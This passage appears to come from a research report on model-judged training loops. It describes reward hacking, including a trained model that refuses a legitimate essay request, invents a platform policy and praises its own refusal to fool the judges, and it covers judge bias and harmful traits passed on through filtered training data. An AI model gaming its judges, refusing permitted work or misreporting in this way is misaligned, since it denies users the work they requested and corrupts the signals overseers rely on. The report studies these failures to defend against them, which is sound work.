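Examples in which a *user* faces an ethical dilemma and the AI gives advice worked better, though they look quite unlike the tests. About 3 million tokens of them brought the same improvement as 85 million tokens of practice dilemmas, and the trained model also did better on the audit. Claude produced the data by writing each answer, reviewing the whole conversation against the relevant part of its constitution (Anthropic's statement of how it should behave), and then rewriting the answer. Without the rewrite, the trained model misbehaved in 19% of the tests.

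An audit is useful only while it stays separate from training. If developers keep changing the training data until the audit score improves, they are fitting the model to the audit too. This audit also relied on AI judges, which can be fooled, and covered a limited set of situations.

### A procedure for checking an update

These experiments support doing the checks in the following order. A small change to one project's notes may need only a brief version of each check, but an update to a model's weights needs every check in full.

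1. **Measure the noise.** Run the current version at least twice on the same tasks, and try an edit that changes only the wording. If 10 of 171 results change when nothing important has, a real edit has to do clearly better than that. Measure the old and new versions at the same time, and don't reuse an old score that was unusually low or high.

2. **Test on held-out cases.** Choose them before writing the edit, and include cases that differ from the ones that prompted it. Write down which results should change. Keep another set for a final check, and use it only once, after all the edits are in place.

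3. **Check old successes.** Compare the two versions task by task, and count wins and regressions separately. Run any lost task again, since it may have failed by chance. Some regressions should block an update whatever it gains elsewhere. An author that starts revealing private data has not made up for it by fixing eight spreadsheets.

4. **Audit other behaviour.** Look for the opposite mistake, such as too few questions after an edit meant to reduce them. Check unrelated tasks, cost and safety as well. In Wang, Wang and colleagues' study, 8 of the 11 agents that became more reliable also cost more per attempt. For a change to the weights, use an audit that had no influence on the training data.

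5. **Release in stages.** Real users bring tasks that no test set contains. Start with the developer's own staff, as the Claude Code team does, or with a small share of requests. Keep the old version running for comparison, and watch for unexpected changes as well as the intended one. Kutasov and colleagues likewise monitor a large training run after a fix has worked in small experiments.

6. **Keep a way back.** Save the old version and record why each edit went in. GRASP stores every skill as a separate file with the failure that prompted it, the test result that justified it and the skill it replaced, so a person can undo one edit and leave the rest. With weights, a developer can restore the whole earlier model, but removing a single lesson usually means training again without the data that taught it.

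## What goes wrong when models keep judging and training one another?

A gate keeps an update when the author model's score rises, even if its work hasn't improved. Tests with definite answers limit this risk, but many loops rely on another model's ratings, and the author model can learn to produce whatever its judge rates highly. Researchers call it *reward hacking* when a model earns a high reward without doing what the developer wanted.

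### Authors that learn to please the judge

Reward hacking can happen without any training. In *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement*, Pan, He and colleagues (2024) had GPT-3.5 act as both author and judge for 23 college application essays. In each of five rounds, the judge scored the essay and wrote feedback, and the author then rewrote the essay. Three paid readers scored each version using the same rubric, and no reader saw two versions of the same essay.

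The judge's scores climbed well above the readers' scores, which fell in the last round. Both sets of scores kept rising only for grammar and punctuation. A copy of the judge that saw one essay at a time, without the earlier rounds, gave scores that stayed close to the readers'. The gap between the judge's and readers' scores also became statistically insignificant when the author and judge saw different numbers of earlier rounds. Pan and colleagues suspect that two copies of a model with the same history come to misread the rubric in the same way. GPT-4 inflated its scores less than the other model tested, and both models are now old. Still, it's easy to have a fresh session score the final version without seeing the earlier ones.

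A rising score is weak evidence of better work when it comes from the same critic that guided the revisions. In *Improving Collaborative Storytelling with a Multi-Agent Framework Based on Large Language Models* (Valdivia and Burelli, 2026), a small model wrote stories for children aged three to six. Another model, the editor, critiqued and scored each story, and the writer tried again. Average scores rose with all five editors tested. But each editor was scoring changes it had asked for, and it could see the earlier story and its own earlier evaluation. The researchers describe the score as the quality perceived by the editor. It shows that the writer learned to satisfy the editor, but children might not like the later stories any better.

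### A separate judge can be fooled too

Training puts much more pressure on a judge than five rounds of editing. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, tested whether a judge that reasons before scoring is harder to exploit. They used two levels of judge:

1. The large model gpt-oss-120b scored about 164,000 answers from 0 to 9.
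2. Smaller Qwen3 models learned to reproduce its scores. Some gave a score immediately, while others first wrote out their reasoning, which they had learned from gpt-oss-120b's reasoning.
3. Three author models, with 4 to 8 billion parameters, trained with GRPO to raise the smaller judges' scores.
4. The large judge, which had given the authors no rewards, scored their answers to 1,000 new requests.

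Nearly all the models being trained eventually got close to full marks from the judges that trained them. When those judges didn't reason, the large judge's scores rose at first and then fell. Larger training judges delayed the fall but didn't prevent it. With reasoning judges, scores from both the training judges and the large judge rose, so the problem appeared to be solved.

The researchers then read the answers. One request was for at least 350 words on the habits a person should change to become successful. An author based on Llama 3.1 8B refused, claiming that platform policy forbade it to write text. It then added a marker suggesting that its response was over. After the marker, it wrote a note praising the refusal and made up a policy that banned essays about habits. The researchers found this strategy in more than 100 of the answers they inspected.

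In the Arena-Hard-V2 benchmark, GPT-4.1 compared each model's answers with those of Gemini 2.0 Flash. The same author model scored 89.6% on creative writing, just above DeepSeek-R1 (89.2%) and below OpenAI's o3 (92.4%), but only 39.1% on hard prompts. Another author model, trained with a judge that compared two answers at a time, scored 90.8% on creative writing and 86.2% on hard prompts. It added requirements that its own answer met, and GPT-4.1 tended to treat them as if the user had set them.

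A judge's agreement with the large judge on ordinary answers didn't predict what would happen in training.

| Training judge | Agreement with gpt-oss-120b (maximum 100) | Who gave the trained authors high scores |
|---|---|---|
| 14B, no reasoning | 87.8 | Training judge only |
| 14B, no reasoning, with a rubric for each request | 89.7 | Training judge only |
| 8B, reasoning, without copying gpt-oss-120b's reasoning | 86.0 | Training judge only |
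| 8B, reasoning copied from gpt-oss-120b | 89.3 | Both judges |

Only the judges that had learned from gpt-oss-120b's reasoning produced authors that fooled gpt-oss-120b. A likely explanation is that these judges inherited its weaknesses, so an author that learned to exploit a judge could also exploit gpt-oss-120b. GPT-4.1 was also fooled, even though it had no part in the training. But it comes from the same developer as gpt-oss-120b, so the experiment doesn't show how well the trick would work on other developers' models. The other two authors, based on Qwen models, did worse on the benchmark.

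The obvious fixes failed. A penalty for moving too far from the starting model didn't stop the hacking with non-reasoning judges. The large judge's instructions already included rules against manipulative answers, but it missed the trick even after several attempts to make those rules more specific. One useful warning sign was that the large judge's scores rose slowly for 700 to 1,000 training steps and then much faster, presumably when the models being trained found the trick. A developer who sees a sudden jump like this should read the answers before trusting the scores.

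### Judges that favour their own family

A judge can also be biased when the model it is judging isn't trying to exploit it. *CSWBench* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested this with stories in Chinese that switch to English at certain points. Twelve models wrote the stories, and GPT-5.6 Sol and DeepSeek-V4-Flash scored them out of 20 without knowing which model wrote each one. Three people also rated 324 of them. To avoid counting a high score for better writing as bias, the researchers measured how far each judge's score was above or below the human average for the same story.

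GPT-5.6 Sol judged its own short stories 0.45 points more generously than those by other families, and stories by two other GPT models 0.52 points more generously. The difference between these figures could easily be chance, so the preference seems to be for the family's writing and not specifically for its own. DeepSeek's model showed no clear preference for its own short stories. Neither judge showed a clear preference for its own long stories, but each had written only 12 of those compared, so a moderate bias could have gone unnoticed.

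Removing the GPT judge's scores for GPT stories left the ranking of the twelve models unchanged. A half-point difference in one judge's scores could still change the order of models that are closer together. Averaging two judges would reduce the difference to about 0.25 points, which is still more than GPT-5.6 Sol's 0.20-point lead over DeepSeek-V4-Flash on short stories.

Other studies disagree about how common this preference is. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), every judge ranked its own medical answers more favourably than outside judges did, and removing the scoring rubric made no difference. But *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) found no significant self-preference in blind judging after controlling for answer quality and judge strictness. Labelling an answer as the judge's own raised its score, whoever had written it. So hiding the author's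 name is a sensible precaution, although the judge can still see the writing style.

The disagreement is partly about what counts as bias, since a strong model that prefers its own answers may be right. *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (2026) cites a study in which 20 judges compared answers of equal quality. Eight favoured their own answers and nine favoured the other model's. The evidence on critiques is also mixed. In *Generating Constructive Feedback on Stories via Reinforcement Learning* (2026), judges chose between written critiques of the same story. Compared with the other judges, a Gemma judge favoured its own family by 3.8 percentage points and a Llama judge by 2.6, while a Qwen judge was 2.8 points harsher on its own family.

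### Judges that favour their students

Training can create a similar bias between models from different families. A model trained on a teacher model's answers picks up the teacher's style, and the teacher may then overrate its work. Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Preference Leakage*. They had GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B each answer 30,000 prompts, and trained a separate copy of a student model on each set of answers. The three teachers then compared the students' work.

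Let $W$ be the share of comparisons a student wins when its own teacher is the judge, and $V$ the share it wins when the other student's teacher is the judge. The student's advantage from having its own teacher as judge is

$$\frac{W-V}{W+V}$$

The *preference leakage score* is the average of this figure for the two students. If each student wins 60% of comparisons when its own teacher judges and 40% when the other teacher does, the score is 20%. Since both teachers judge the same answers, a difference in quality between the students doesn't by itself produce a high score.

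The score for GPT-4o and Gemini was 23.6% with Mistral 7B as the student and 27.9% with Qwen 2.5 14B. Li, Sun and colleagues then varied the relationship between the judge and the source of Mistral 7B's training data.

| Source of the student's training data | Leakage score |
|---|---|
| The judge itself | 23.6% |
| A model trained on the judge's answers | 19.3% to 22.3% |
| A closely related model in the judge's family | 8.9% |
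| A more distant model in the judge's family | 2.8% |

The bias hardly weakened after passing through an intermediate model (second row), which matters for long chains of training. The bias depended much more on the training method. When the students learned from the teachers' preferences with DPO instead of copying their answers, the score was 5.2%. When the teachers' answers were only examples in the prompt, there was no bias in the students' favour (−2.7%).

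The judges couldn't reliably recognise their students' work, but a small classifier could tell the three students apart 82.4% of the time. In a later test, rewriting the answers to remove their style reduced the score for the GPT and Gemini pair from 17.5% to 9.0%. So the judges seem to respond partly to a familiar style without recognising where it comes from.

A critique loop can easily create this problem if the same model writes the critiques, produces the revised drafts that the author model learns to copy, and scores the author model after training. Similarly, GPT-5 both taught and judged Du and colleagues' CriticGen. The simplest remedy is to use a judge unrelated to the training data. When that isn't possible, adjusting the judge's scores with a held-out set can help. On answers that people had already compared, this adjustment reduced Li, Sun and colleagues' measure of biased errors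 from 17.8 to 7.3. Changing the judge's prompt didn't help.

### Traits hidden in harmless-looking data

A model trained on another model's output can pick up its preferences as well as its style, even when that output is only numbers. *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data* (Cloud, Le and colleagues, 2026) describes experiments, first reported in 2025, in which researchers told a model to love owls and had it write sequences of numbers. They removed everything except correctly formatted numbers, then trained a fresh copy of the original model on what was left. After training, the copy named the owl as its favourite animal more than 60% of the time, up from 12%. The researchers call this *subliminal learning*.

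Harmful traits can pass from teacher to student in the same way. The researchers trained GPT-4.1 on insecure code, which made it misbehave in unrelated conversations, and then had it solve school mathematics problems. They kept only solutions with correct answers and no sign of bad behaviour. A student model trained on those solutions gave misaligned replies to about 8% of neutral questions, compared with less than 1% for students of well-behaved teachers. Some of its replies recommended murder. Many critique loops keep only revisions with correct answers, which could let such a trait through.

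The effect is strongest when teacher and student start from the same model. Cloud and colleagues consider a teacher that has taken one small training step from the same starting weights as the student. They prove that a small step towards imitating *any* of the teacher's outputs never moves the student away from what the teacher learned, and almost always moves it closer. In most of their experiments with different starting models, the trait didn't pass to the student. It also didn't pass when a model read the numbers in its prompt instead of training on them, which is some reassurance about feedback kept in stored instructions.

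Useful skills can also pass from teacher to student. In *Beyond Owls* (2026), a student trained on a teacher's answers to unrelated instructions improved at counting letters by 16.8 percentage points. A student built on a different model did not improve.

But a shared starting point isn't strictly necessary. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) trained thousands of small students on number sequences and looked for those that preferred the teacher's favorite animal more strongly than any student in the control group did.

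| Teacher and student | Students above every control | Median gain among these students |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Same starting weights, different order of training data | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Different starting weights and order of data | 19% | 0.8 points |
| Different architecture | 14% | 2.5 points |

Results with larger models are similar but less consistent. In *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026), a million number sequences from a Qwen model that preferred cats led a Llama student to name cats in a few percent of answers, up from none in 1,000, compared with 57% to 80% for a Qwen student. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) found no transfer between Qwen and OLMo, another open model.

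The training method and the prompt also matter. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) found the effect only with LoRA, a common method that trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones unchanged. The effect disappeared when they trained all the weights. It also depended on using the same system prompt (the standing instructions placed before a conversation) in training and testing. One student that had learned to prefer wolves mentioned them in 50.4% of answers with the original prompt and 12.9% with an empty one. However, Tang and colleagues found transfer when they trained all the weights of a small model, so avoiding LoRA is not a reliable defence.

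They also found that transfer was more consistent and took less training with on-policy distillation, which many methods for training on critiques use. The student's text never mentioned the animal, but the teacher's probabilities for animal words still influenced the student. Excluding those words from training sharply reduced the effect but didn't eliminate it.

Balcells Obeso and colleagues reported in October 2026 that training data could pass a safety screen and still make a model misaligned. Using a teacher built on a different model from the student reduces the risk of subliminal learning, but this isn't possible in self-critique or self-distillation, where the model is its own teacher.

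### Output that grows alike

A mild preference can reduce variety if training keeps repeating it. Suppose an author writes half its stories in style A and half in style B. In each round it writes pairs of stories, and the judge picks A in 60% of the mixed pairs. If the author learns to reproduce the mix of styles among the winners, the share of A changes from $p$ to

$$p + 0.2\,p(1-p)$$

A's share rises from 50% to 55% after one round and to 89% after ten. Readers who prefer B will then find little they like, even though the judge's preference for A was only ever slight. The average score may rise throughout, so a gate based only on that score won't detect the loss of B.

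Few studies have directly measured the loss of variety in critique loops. The refusals in Liu and colleagues' experiment are an extreme case, since refusing replaced all the different answers that the requests called for. Ye and Benton also saw drafts become repetitive after long training on an expert model's scores. Neither result shows how quickly variety disappears in ordinary use, or how much of the loss comes from the critic's comments rather than the judge's scores.

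Hiding each author's revisions from the others, as in blind peer review, may preserve some variety. To check for lost variety, a developer can also give the old and new authors the same 50 requests and compare how often each repeats the same openings, plots or arguments. Some loss of variety is harmless or even useful, because ten correct programs that use the same method are better than ten that differ only because some contain mistakes.

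### Wrong comments that come back

A wrong comment on one draft usually damages only that draft, but a wrong rule in the author's stored instructions can affect every task it seems to apply to. For example, suppose a critic wrongly decides that date ranges in a project leave out the last day. If the author saves this as a rule, its next sales report will also leave out the last day. A later critic that reads the same instructions may then approve the report because it follows the rule.

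At GPT-5.2's error rate in the *Nature*-family study, an author that turned 100 comments into rules would have about 14 bad ones. If each applied independently to one task in 50, the chance that a task would meet at least one of them is

$$1-0.98^{14} \approx 0.25$$

So a quarter of tasks would be at risk even though most of the rules were sound. Deleting a bad rule fixes the instructions, but if the developer has already trained on the author's reports, the mistake may also be in the model's weights.

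Researchers have measured the harm from unreliable lessons, but not how long a single wrong comment continues to have an effect. The closest result is that ACE's accuracy fell by 3.4 points when it learned to label financial terms without seeing the right answers. Tayal and colleagues warn that someone could plant false memories that change an agent's behaviour across sessions.

### What each safeguard can miss

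A judge that takes no part in training can show when the training judge's scores no longer reflect quality, as gpt-oss-120b did with the non-reasoning judges. But it can miss a trick that works on both judges, and it becomes less independent if developers keep using its scores to choose between versions.

Flattery doesn't change test results, and a critic can check a claim against its source. These checks would reject a refusal to write the sales-export function, whatever excuse the model gave. But they can't determine whether a story is dull, and a faulty test can mislead both author and critic. Tayal and colleagues note that a model can also misidentify the cause of an error even when the error message is accurate. Checking the answers would not have flagged the misaligned teacher's mathematics solutions, because the answers were correct.

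People who read a sample of outputs can catch faults that no one thought to test for. The fake refusals would have been obvious to anyone who read a few. Rare faults are harder to find this way. If 1% of outputs have a serious fault, a random sample of 100 will miss it 37% of the time, and it takes a sample of about 300 to reduce that to 5%. Reading doesn't help with subliminal learning, because the numbers generated by a model that prefers owls look like any other numbers.

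Using critics from several developers reduces the influence of any one model family's preferences, but the critics may still share some preferences. *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* found that judges had no detectable preference for their own model's writing but shared a preference for text written by models. A low leakage score can hide such shared preferences. GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 had scores close to zero when they judged each other's students, which shows that their preferences were similar, not that people would agree with them. Comparing some of the judges' choices with human choices would help show whether people do agree.

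None of these safeguards reliably detects a hidden trait that the tests don't trigger. Cloud and colleagues suggest that safety evaluations should also examine where a model and its training data came from. In a critique loop, a developer can record which model wrote each critique and revision, and which base model that model was built on. If one of those models later turns out to be misaligned, the developer can identify every model trained on its critiques or revisions.
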